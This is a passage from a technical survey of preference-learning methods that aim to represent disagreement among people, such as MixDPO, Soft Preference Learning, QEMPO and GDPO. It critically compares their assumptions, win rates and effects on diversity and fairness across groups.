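If β has only one possible value, this is the DPO loss.

For example, suppose Δ is 2 and β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5. People with the low value pick the better response with probability σ(1), or 73%, and people with the high value almost always pick it, so the average probability is about 87%. Giving everyone the average β of 2.75 would instead yield σ(5.5), or 99.6%. The true average is lower because people with the high β are already close to 100%, so their probability can't rise enough to offset the lower probability of the others.

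MixDPO draws a new β for every comparison, even when the same person made several. Economists usually keep a person's coefficients fixed across repeated choices, so each choice is evidence about that person's coefficients. In the example, someone who picks the worse response almost certainly has the low β, so their chance of picking the better one next time is 73%, but MixDPO would still predict 87%.

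### Computing the average

*MixDPO* tries two families of distribution, both of which allow only positive values of β. Training adjusts the distribution's parameters together with the policy.

In the log-normal version, β = exp(μ + sε), where ε is a standard normal random number. Each training step draws 16 values of ε, computes σ(βΔ) for each and averages the results. Since β is a smooth function of μ and s, the usual gradient methods can adjust both. The logarithm of a 16-sample mean is slightly too low on average, so the gradients have a small bias, although the paper describes them as unbiased.

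The gamma version has a shape k and a rate λ, with a mean of k/λ, and needs no sampling. When Δ is positive, the logistic function expands into a series:

σ(βΔ) = 1 − exp(−βΔ) + exp(−2βΔ) − …

The average of exp(−nβΔ) over a gamma distribution is (λ/(λ + nΔ))^k, so

E[σ(βΔ)] = 1 − (λ/(λ + Δ))^k + (λ/(λ + 2Δ))^k − …

For a negative Δ, the probability is one minus the value for −Δ. The researchers cut the series off after 1,000 terms. It converges slowly when Δ is near zero, as it is at the start of training.

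Both versions add little training time. The log-normal version took 1.02 times as long to train as DPO, and the gamma version took 1.1 times as long.

### Win rates

The researchers trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on three datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment both have many annotators and prompts likely to cause disagreement. Community Alignment's 3,196 annotators come from several cultures, although the experiments used only its English comparisons. Anthropic HH, where preferences vary less, served as a control. The researchers first applied supervised fine-tuning to each model on the same dataset, then trained it on about 55,000 comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo judged the resulting model's responses to 425 test prompts against those of the supervised fine-tuned model.

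The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from DPO.

| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6%* | 62.3%* |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6%* |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
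| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2%* |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9%* |

MixDPO's significant gains were all with Pythia, and its two significant losses were both with the gamma version on Anthropic HH. The gains on PRISM are about as large after a correction for length, so longer answers don't explain them. On Community Alignment, Pythia did worse than its starting point under every method, so MixDPO only made the decline smaller.

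An appendix gives different win rates for what appear to be the same settings. On PRISM with Pythia, DPO scores 58.7% in the appendix and 51.1% in the main table, a difference nearly as large as the 8.5-point advantage over DPO that the main table reports for the log-normal version of MixDPO. In the appendix, that advantage is only 2.3 points, and the gamma version's is 5.3 points instead of 11.2. On Anthropic HH with Pythia, the log-normal version is 2.4 points ahead of DPO in the main table but 4.3 points behind in the appendix.

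The appendix also covers versions that kept the starting distribution of β fixed during training. Learning the distribution, at the rate used in the main table, gave a higher win rate than keeping it fixed in only seven of 12 cases. On PRISM with Pythia, the log-normal version scored 63.5% with a fixed distribution and 61.0% with a learned one, so the improved results there didn't come from accurately estimating how the strength of people's preferences varies.

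The spread of β also does not explain the failures on Anthropic HH. The two starting distributions have nearly the same mean (0.12) and standard deviation (about 0.08), but without learning, the log-normal version scored 70.5% with Pythia and the gamma version scored 47.3%. The cause could be the shape of the gamma distribution near zero or the way the researchers computed it.

A fairer comparison would also have tried several values of β for DPO instead of only 0.1. Kruzhilov shows that β multiplies the gradient as well as setting the balance between preferences and the reference policy, so changing it also changes how fast the policy learns. When he trained a four-billion-parameter model at a fixed learning rate, it moved further from its reference at a β of 0.002 than at 0.01, but barely moved at 0.0005. MixDPO starts with a higher average β than DPO and then changes it during training.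 Some of its gains could therefore come from a different effective learning rate, although the MixDPO experiments used RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales gradients and probably weakens this effect.

### Margins for subgroups

The researchers also compared preference margins on PRISM, using Pythia. Both versions of MixDPO had margins at least as wide as DPO's for every age, gender, education and employment group, and for all three kinds of conversation. The average margins improved whether the researchers weighted comparisons or groups equally. This matters because DPO had worked less well for small groups. With Llama, the education groups with the fewest comparisons tended to have the narrowest margins on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

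However, the loss itself favours wider margins. In the example with two values of β, predicted agreement reaches 87% at a gap of 2, whereas a constant β of 2.75 would give the same prediction at a gap of 0.68. With MixDPO's initial gamma distribution, predicted agreement reaches 95% at a gap of about 50, compared with about 30 for DPO with a β of 0.1. As with EM-DPO, wider margins are therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned more about what people prefer. The share of each group's comparisons that the policy orders correctly would be a better test.

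### What the learned variance measures

*MixDPO* presents the variance of β as a measure of how much preference strength varies within a dataset. During training, this variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH and more slowly on PRISM and Community Alignment. Across several base models, it was generally highest for Community Alignment, lower for PRISM and lowest for Anthropic HH.

The variances are hard to compare because they depend on the units of β. Doubling every β and halving every Δ leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but multiplies the variance by four. The average β was also lower on Anthropic HH, so part of the difference in variance may come from the units. The standard deviation divided by the mean would not depend on them.

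The variance can also reflect differences other than strength of preference. Hess and Train show that when a model allows people to differ only in scale, its estimate of that variation includes at least some of any other variation in their tastes. If such a model fits better than a standard logit, this shows only that people differ in some way. Hess and Train point out that many published studies mistakenly treat these estimates as pure differences in scale.

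The learned β also depends on the policy's own errors. If the policy ranks many pairs wrongly by wide margins, lowering β reduces the loss, even if the annotators were perfectly consistent. For this reason, Khorasani and colleagues, who learn a similar quantity, do not interpret it as annotator noise.

PRISM would allow a more direct check of whether β measures strength of preference, because its participants rated responses on a slider. If it does, datasets or prompts with a wider spread of rating gaps should produce a wider spread of β.

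### People who want opposite things

If Δ is positive, σ(βΔ) is above one half for every positive β. MixDPO therefore assumes that everyone leans towards the same response and differs only in how reliably they choose it. This assumption fits Ann and Carla, who both want the short necklace answer but care about it to different degrees, though not Ann and Ben, who want different answers.

MixDPO, like a single reward function, represents the population of 60% thorough readers and 40% brief readers as slightly favouring the long answer, and it treats the brief readers' choices as noise. If the two groups are equal in size, the best-fitting gap between the two answers is zero, and every β predicts an even split. The data on that pair then give no information about the distribution of β, so the learned variance can fail to reflect the deepest disagreements.

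MixDPO can even give a dissenting minority less influence than DPO does. Under the model, a choice that contradicts the policy may have come from someone with a low β, who chooses almost at random. With the starting gamma distribution, a comparison that the policy orders wrongly by a gap of 50 has less than a third of the influence on the policy that it would have under DPO with a β of 0.1. This reduced influence is useful if the choice was a mistake but harmful if it was a firm minority view. The researchers acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

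Allowing β to be negative wouldn't solve this. Someone with a negative β would prefer the worse response in every pair, so a person who disagreed with the majority about length would also prefer wrong answers to right ones. To represent Ben, a model needs separate random weights for features such as length and accuracy.

*MixDPO* cites a theorem by McFadden and Train that mixed logit can approximate almost any model in which people choose what they value most. But the theorem allows multiple random weights on suitably chosen functions of the options' features, so it doesn't apply to a model with one random number. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, note that practitioners often misread the theorem, which also requires the right distribution of weights.

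Fiebig and colleagues tested how well differences in scale alone explain people's choices, using ten datasets on matters such as medical tests, mobile phones and pizza delivery. A model with varying scale beat the usual mixed logit on all ten by two standard criteria that penalise complexity. The best model varied only scale on three datasets and also let tastes vary in other ways on the other seven. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (2010) finds that ignoring differences in taste has serious consequences, while ignoring differences in scale may matter much less for predictions such as how people respond to prices. A method that models only differences in strength therefore captures real variation but omits differences in taste, which are often more important.

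### Strength that depends on the prompt

MixDPO uses the same distribution of β for every prompt, although people probably agree more about arithmetic than about the best city to live in. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the strength of preference for each prompt. It starts from the Mallows model, which assumes a central ranking of the responses to each prompt. The probability that a person gives a given ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the ranking's distance from the central one and φ, the dispersion, lies between 0 and 1. When φ is close to 0, nearly everyone gives the central ranking, and when it is 1, all rankings are equally likely.

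One version of the method measures distance by the squared differences in rank. Its loss is the DPO loss with the implicit reward gap multiplied by −2·log φ, so a multiplier of 1 gives ordinary DPO. If φ is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.21, and the method predicts that 55% of people will prefer the better response when the implicit reward gap is 1. If φ is 0.2, the multiplier is 3.2, and the prediction for the same gap is 96%. Another version measures distance by counting the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, and its loss uses a different curve in place of the logistic function.

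Chen and colleagues estimate φ from the language model's uncertainty about the next word, averaged along the two responses, rather than from disagreement between people. The estimated dispersion is low for a question about the capital of Kentucky and high for one about overcoming fear. But the model's uncertainty can also be high because the same answer can be worded in many ways, or low on a question that divides people. Chen and colleagues checked the estimate on simulated rankings, not on recorded human disagreement.

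With β at 0.1, the method's two versions had win rates of 57.7% and 53.3% against DPO on Anthropic HH, with GPT-4 as the judge. For Llama3-8B, the method's length-controlled win rate on a standard benchmark was 43.1%, compared with 42.6% for DPO. Chen and colleagues leave open why the method does better. The Mallows model has only one central ranking per prompt, so it can't represent groups with opposing preferences either.

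Khorasani and colleagues use strength labels given by annotators. They subtract a margin from the implicit reward gap, so that a stronger preference requires a wider gap, then divide by a scale that depends on the prompt. The labels can help separate the scale from the rewards, but only if they aren't differences between fixed scores. Suppose annotators prefer response A to B and B to C, each by one step. If they prefer A to C by two steps, scores of 2, 1 and 0 explain all three labels, and the scale remains undetermined. If they prefer A to C by only one step, no fixed scores explain the labels, and the scale can be determined, provided the model's predictions for each comparison are known.

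The researchers fit a single network that predicts the scale from features of the prompt, because most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses. A version that also corrects for length beat DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of test prompts, according to a reward model. Those figures combine the effects of the margins, the scale and the length correction.

*SP^2DPO* (2026) instead uses a language model to judge how far apart the two responses are. It then gives each comparison a fixed β between 0.03 and 0.3, with higher values for wider differences. This adds an estimate of preference strength, but the estimate reflects the language model's opinion rather than the annotator's.

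### A distribution over scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues attach the uncertainty to the response instead of the comparison. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the scores for response a follow a normal distribution with mean m(a) and variance v(a), and the probability that a beats b is

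Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(v(a) + v(b)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve like the logistic function. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

Unlike MixDPO, this method can represent a response that some people like and others hate, by giving it a high variance. However, it draws the scores of the two responses independently, so it can represent that people are divided about the long necklace answer, but not that the people who dislike it are the ones who like the short answer. If two responses have the same mean, the first version predicts an even split whatever their variances, so it has to learn the variances from comparisons with other responses.

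Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic HH by measuring the share of variation in scores explained by the responses. With the normal distribution, this share was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness. It fell to 0.53 for a model trained on both. The method had detected a conflict between the two criteria without data on which one each annotator had used.

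A developer can also use the distributions to avoid responses that some people would rate very badly, by ranking each response by a low score in its range instead of its average. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both criteria preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. The version with evenly spaced scores preferred it for 32% when ranking by the average, but for only 13% when ranking by the score at the bottom 1% of the range. With the low-score ranking, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The same rule would protect the minority that finds y₂ offensive, provided the reward model had learned that a tenth of people give y₂ a very low score.

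## Reproducing the range of views in a population

A model can avoid answers that a minority hates and still not express that minority's views. The optimal policy under standard training gives the majority's answer far more often than the size of the majority would justify. A different training objective can correct this with some loss of quality, and so can training directly on survey results. Neither works for views that never appear among the responses people compare. More varied outputs also don't necessarily serve people more fairly.

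### Three aims

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hypothetical survey about the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55% of the votes, better access to education and training 20%, a universal basic income 15% and lower taxes on the wealthy 10%. A model could reflect this population in several ways, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three of them.

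An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, so its reply would set out all four proposals. The name comes from the Overton window, which in political science is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers meet this standard, and including too many produces false balance.

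A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer names. If a user asks how a supporter of basic income sees an issue, the model gives that view faithfully. This risks stereotyping, since people who share a label such as a nationality or a religion disagree with each other.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 55% of that population favoured a higher minimum wage and 10% favoured tax cuts, the model would recommend each policy at those rates over many conversations. This suits a researcher who wants to pilot a survey on simulated respondents. It is an odder goal for an assistant, because a person who asks once gets one opinion picked at random. The approach also requires a reference population, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't obviously have, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their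 popularity.

Varying the wording achieves none of these aims, since a model could recommend a higher minimum wage in a hundred different phrasings and never mention the other proposals. Matching a population's overall totals can also hide errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of two equally large groups, one with 80% in favour of an option and the other with 20%. A model that swapped the two figures would still match the overall 50%.

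### Why standard training narrows outputs

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the reference policy makes the two equally probable. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The penalised optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so it makes A more probable than B by a factor of

(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of A over B are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives A 98% of the time. Only β = 1 reproduces the 60/40 split. Slocum and colleagues, who prove the general result for RLHF and DPO, report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, an answer that 20% of people prefer would appear about once in a million responses.

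The correct vote share can still be recovered from the implicit rewards of a policy trained with DPO, but users see answers sampled from the policy's sharpened probabilities.

Setting β to 1 works in this example only because the reference policy is evenly split. If the reference wrote A 10% of the time, a policy trained with β = 1 would write A just 14% of the time, although most people prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty passes the reference policy's biases on to the trained policy even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. Replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with another measure from the same broad family doesn't remove the problem.

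These results describe the optimum, and a developer who stops training early may stay well short of it. Xiao and colleagues regard early stopping as only a partial remedy because the optimum itself remains skewed.

Sharpening is also desirable when disagreement comes from mistakes. If 60% of annotators pick the correct solution to a sum and 40% pick a wrong one because they overlook an error, a model that reproduces this split will get the sum wrong 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic HH and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. Developers can't tell noise from conflicting views in anonymous comparisons, so restoring the losing answers brings back some errors along with the minority opinions.

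### How aligned models differ from base models

When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, it kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. The model's output lost variety here even though the task didn't involve any group's opinion.

On contested questions, alignment training changes the form of diversity in a model's answers as well as the amount. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake et al. (2024) compared versions of Llama 2 on yes-or-no questions. They sampled five answers per question and used GPT-4 to classify the stance of each. The base model mostly argued one side per answer, while the aligned model mostly presented both. Lake et al. describe this as a fall in distributional pluralism and a rise in Overton pluralism. They attribute most of the apparent loss of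 diversity to the aligned model combining information in a single answer and leaving out irrelevant or unhelpful content.

Giving a two-sided answer to a yes-or-no question is fairly easy, but the income question would need four sides. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed several community-specific models and another model to summarise their outputs.

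The harm to steerability seems clearer. Sorensen's thesis, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, finds that current instruction tuning makes models worse at adopting subjective judgements and at matching distributions. Pretrained models do both better but follow instructions too poorly to be a practical substitute. As a remedy, the thesis proposes Spectrum Tuning, which uses more than 40 datasets to train a model to infer from examples which judgements or distribution to reproduce.

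### Separating diversity from closeness to the reference

The penalty in standard training combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The entropy H(π) measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the policy often produces responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. A single β weights both terms, so a developer who lowers it to let the policy move further from the reference also weakens the reward for diversity.

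Xiao and colleagues keep only the entropy term. By solving a differential equation, they show that the policy's probabilities match the preferences in the reward model when training maximises the average reward plus the entropy H(π). The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which gives a 60/40 split whatever the reference policy is. Because most strings of words are not sentences, they condition the method on responses that resemble natural language. The method, which they call preference matching, still uses a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

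In their experiments, preference matching reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% for the smaller OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). More than half of the divergence remained in both models.

A policy can also match its reward model and still misrepresent the population. In the earlier example with three types of reader, a single Bradley-Terry model gives long, medium and short summaries almost equal rewards, so a policy trained with preference matching would produce each about a third of the time. But if every reader chose one of the three, 39% would choose long, 22% medium and 39% short. The method therefore corrects the sharpening but not the reward model's errors about a divided population.

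Slocum and colleagues keep both quantities but give them separate weights. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Setting α equal to β recovers standard training. The method also has a direct version with no separate reward model, whose loss is

−log σ( α·log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − β·log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The table shows how often the optimal policy gives answer A when 60% of people prefer it, first with a reference policy that gives each answer equally often and then with one that gives A 10% of the time.

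| Objective | Even reference | Reference that rarely writes A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| Standard, β = 1 | 60% | 14% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 88% | 72% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 55% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 60% |

The ratio α/β acts like a temperature for whole responses. The ordinary temperature setting flattens the probabilities of each next word as the model writes. Over a long response, the extra chance of an odd word accumulates, and one odd word makes the next more likely. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, a story written at a temperature of 1.4 breaks down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of complete responses but keeps their order, so at the optimum a garbled story stays less probable than a good one.

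### Measuring diversity and its cost

To compare the two kinds of temperature, Slocum and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B on Anthropic HH and generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured diversity in three ways:

- the average distance between responses after converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning
- GPT-4o-mini's rating, from 1 to 5, of how far groups of four responses disagree logically
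- its rating of how much their content and ideas differ

The three quality measures were win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark made up mostly of programming and business questions, average score from a separate reward model, and closeness to the reference policy. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than ordinary temperature scaling on all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. On six of the nine, it also beat temperature scaling combined with filters that block improbable words.

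Quality still fell as diversity rose. Matching the proportions of views in a population requires α = 1, which is ten times the β in these experiments, and Slocum and colleagues got the best results with a setting between that and standard training. Their method makes proportional representation possible in principle, but they don't recommend it in practice.

Diversity can also help in problem-solving, because a second attempt is more useful if it differs from the first. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, a model trained with Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than one trained with DPO when each had 128 attempts. DPO did better on easy and medium problems.

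Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose QEMPO in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. The method maximizes the policy's entropy while keeping its average reward at least as high as standard training would achieve. It drops the reference policy. They trained four models on UltraFeedback and scored diversity as the average of measures for vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure. GPT-4o scored quality out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Each cell below gives diversity first and quality second.

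| Model | Before training | Standard training | Soft Preference Learning | QEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 |

QEMPO improved on standard training in both quality and diversity for every model. Soft Preference Learning produced the most varied answers with Qwen2.5-7B, but with both Llama models its answers were lower in quality than the starting model's, and with the larger one they were also less varied. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the separation of entropy from cross-entropy, which they think makes training sensitive to the starting model.

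But QEMPO would not help the 40% who prefer answer B. With only two answers, the average reward depends entirely on how often the policy gives A, so a policy that matches the reward of standard training must also give A 98% of the time. QEMPO can spread probability only among responses that earn similar rewards. This is useful for stories and synonyms, and it explains how diversity can rise with no loss of quality. Expressing a minority view more often lowers the average reward by definition, so a developer who wants that has to accept a lower score.

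Entropy can also rise in unhelpful ways. When Pan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, the entropy bonus at first made its answers more random, and the reward dropped sharply. Training became stable once they applied the bonus only to correct answers. This fix requires a way to check correctness, which questions of opinion don't have.

### Predicting a belief before answering

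If the aim is to match a population's views, a developer can train on the views themselves. This is the idea behind Group Distributional Preference Optimisation (GDPO), which Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, present as an alternative to both reward models and plain DPO. The model first generates a belief b, such as "very bad job", and then a response that expresses it:

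P(y|x) = Σ P(b|x) · P(y|b, x)

The loss has two parts, one for each step. The first uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the model's probabilities for the beliefs with their shares in the population, and also trains the model to write out the belief in words. The second is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt. A response that criticises the European Union's climate policy is then preferred after "very bad job" and rejected after "very good job", so the two preferences no longer conflict.

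Yao and colleagues built their main dataset from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions as conversations and wrote a response for each survey answer. The dataset had 469 questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa, and they used a separate model for each country. They tested GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, and the table gives the results for Pythia. Distance is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's distribution of beliefs and the country's, which is zero for a perfect match. Consistency is how often GPT-4o judged that the response expressed the belief the model had just stated.

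| Country | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Distance | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| | Consistency | 47.1% | 46.9% | 58.2% |
| Pakistan | Distance | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| | Consistency | 43.5% | 38.7% | 57.1% |
| South Africa | Distance | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |
| | Consistency | 43.9% | 46.9% | 58.8% |

The model's answers started close to the population's views, and DPO moved them further away. The dataset's design makes this predictable. Preferred answers follow the survey shares and rejected answers are chosen at random, so an answer with 56% support beats one with 24% support in the ratio 56 to 24. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, DPO would make the first answer nearly 5,000 times as probable as the second.

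The other baselines all matched the surveys less closely than supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Pythia to learn from examples in the prompt gave distances of 0.134 for the United States and 0.211 for South Africa. Putting five examples in the prompt without training did far worse, with distances of 0.48 to 0.50 for Pythia and above 0.5 for GPT-4o in all three countries.

Most of GDPO's success in matching beliefs comes from the first part of its loss. When Yao and colleagues trained models on each part separately, the preference part did little to bring the distributions closer together. In effect, the model learns the survey percentages because the developer supplies them. The consistency scores show a more serious limit. About four in ten responses did not express the belief the model had stated, so the distribution of views readers encounter could differ considerably from the distribution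 of labels.

In a second test, based on real Amazon reviews of 692 films, the models rated a film from 1 to 5 and then wrote a review to fit the rating. GDPO again came closest to the true distribution of ratings, and its reviews were the most consistent with the ratings it gave.

Both datasets already included the beliefs, as survey answers or star ratings, but ordinary preference datasets don't. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring beliefs with software that detects a text's stance, or treating them as hidden variables, which would bring back the difficulties of identifying hidden types.

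Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, criticise GDPO for depending on an accurate division into beliefs, and instead infer the user's intention from the prompt. Their method still depends on labelling, because the intention module must be trained on labelled intentions. It also has a different aim. In one example, the model is supposed to consider a person's cultural background when asked which drink probably caused "Ali Khalid's" liver disease. This bases the answer on a guess about the person, which risks the stereotyping that Sorensen and colleagues describe, and it doesn't show how common a view is.

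### Candidate responses that hardly differ

All methods that learn from comparisons are limited because people can express a preference only between the responses they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how much those responses vary, as groundwork for the Community Alignment dataset. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose between a default response from Llama 3.3 and three responses the researchers curated to express different values. The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

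People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. But when 21 leading language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter. Only 41% of people fell within the models' range, counting everyone who scored at least as high as the lowest model on both dimensions. The comparison is inexact because people chose among deliberately contrasting texts while the models wrote freely. The models were somewhat less uniform in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some leaned towards traditional values in Hindi.

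Only 15% of sets of four responses sampled from one model included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more randomness in word choice does not necessarily produce different values. Asking the model for four responses at once and telling it that they should "represent diverse values" raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

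They then checked whether the lack of variety affects training. Using prompts from PRISM, they had a GPT-4o judge always prefer the response closer to one chosen value, and trained Llama models on its choices with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. With ordinary sampling, the trained models expressed the chosen value barely more often than the originals, even when the candidate responses came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated sampling from a single model, the trained models won around 70% to 90% of comparisons with the originals. The same judge supplied the training labels and the final scores, so the experiment shows that the choice of candidates affects training, but not how well models would learn real people's values.

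This complicates Oko and colleagues' reassuring result about datasets of the reference policy's own responses, because their guarantee measures the loss only against policies close to the reference. If the reference almost never writes an answer for religious users, the comparison excludes such answers, and training can look close to optimal while neglecting those users. To learn about their preferences, a developer may need to accept some mismatch between the dataset and the reference policy.

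### Letting the user choose

A model could also show several responses and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, work out how much this can achieve. In their setup, a policy generates k responses to a prompt, the user picks the best, and a rival policy generates a single response. They ask what share of users will find at least one of the k responses at least as good as the rival's.

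The best win rate that k responses can guarantee against a single rival response is k/(k + 1), which is one half for one response, three quarters for three and 90% for nine. The proof uses a game with k + 1 players, each of whom submits one response and wins if a randomly chosen user likes it best. The game has an equilibrium in which all the players use the same policy. By symmetry, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and no player can do better by switching policy. A rival facing k responses from the equilibrium policy therefore also wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No method can guarantee more, because if users were indifferent between all responses, the rival would win exactly 1/(k + 1) of the time.

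The guarantee depends on the policy still producing different answers. In the 60/40 example, three responses from the standard policy with β = 0.1 include answer B only 5% of the time, whereas three from a policy that matches the population include it 78% of the time. Nash learning is optimal for a single response but does no better than standard training when several are sampled. When one response beats every other by majority vote, the Nash policy always gives that response, so further samples add nothing.

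Representing small minorities requires a long menu of responses. With three responses, the guarantee covers an answer only if more than a quarter of users like it best, and covering an answer that 10% like best takes ten responses. A policy designed for a menu also gives a weaker guarantee when a user sees only one response. For a policy that is optimal for three responses, the guarantee falls from one half to one quarter. Cai and Zheng suggest that a provider could use a small model to pick from the menu on the user's behalf, but that model would need information about what kind of person the user is. Their results are theoretical, and for more than one response there is no general proof that the usual training procedure, in which the policy plays against itself, reaches the equilibrium.

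### Whether diversity brings fairness

Random variety can make the average user worse off. Suppose every user in the 60/40 population wants to receive the answer they prefer. A policy that always gives A satisfies 60% of them, while one that matches the population satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Matching raises the minority's chance of getting its answer from zero to 40%, which is fairer if what counts is each person's chance beforehand. In the results, though, fewer people are satisfied, and the divide between those who got what they wanted and those who didn't is just as sharp. Giving each answer half the time would also serve the worst-served group better than matching the population, since it would raise the minority's chance to 50%.

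*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses how fairness relates to diversity in a model where the system can ask users what they want. Users fall into two clusters with opposite tastes on a list of features, such as the stops on a holiday itinerary, and each user differs from their cluster on a few features at random. The system asks about some features and guesses the rest. Answering takes the user effort. The developer chooses how much extra weight to give to users who end up badly off.

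Randomising the output never helps in this setting, because the welfare from a random choice is an average over the possible outputs, and at least one of them does as well as the average. All useful diversity therefore comes from users' answers to the system's questions. A little more concern for the badly off can make it worthwhile to ask more questions, which makes the outputs both more varied and fairer. With extreme concern, the best strategy is to ask nothing and give everyone the same output. A few users will have tastes the system cannot guess, and it can help them only by sparing them the effort of answering. Park and colleagues conclude that fairness and diversity have no simple relationship, and that the number of questions the system asks determines whether they rise together.

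The test on real data used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Each question reduced the user's welfare by 0.3 of the benefit of one correct guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average welfare, but people with unusual tastes did poorly. As badly off users were given more weight, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten. It never fell, because the burden of each question was small enough in this test that even a user who answered all ten was better off overall.

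## Fairness between groups served by a single model

A developer who serves everyone the same model has to trade one group's satisfaction against another's, and training sets that trade-off even if nobody thinks about it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences, which can carry moral commitments their designers never intended. Two direct alignment methods make the rule explicit by giving more weight to whichever group is doing worst. In small tests, mostly with simulated people, both improved results for the worst-served group, but few of the tests measured whether this made results worse for the average user. Comparison data can't show which rule is right, and some rules depend on numbers that can't be estimated from any amount of such data.

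### Three goals

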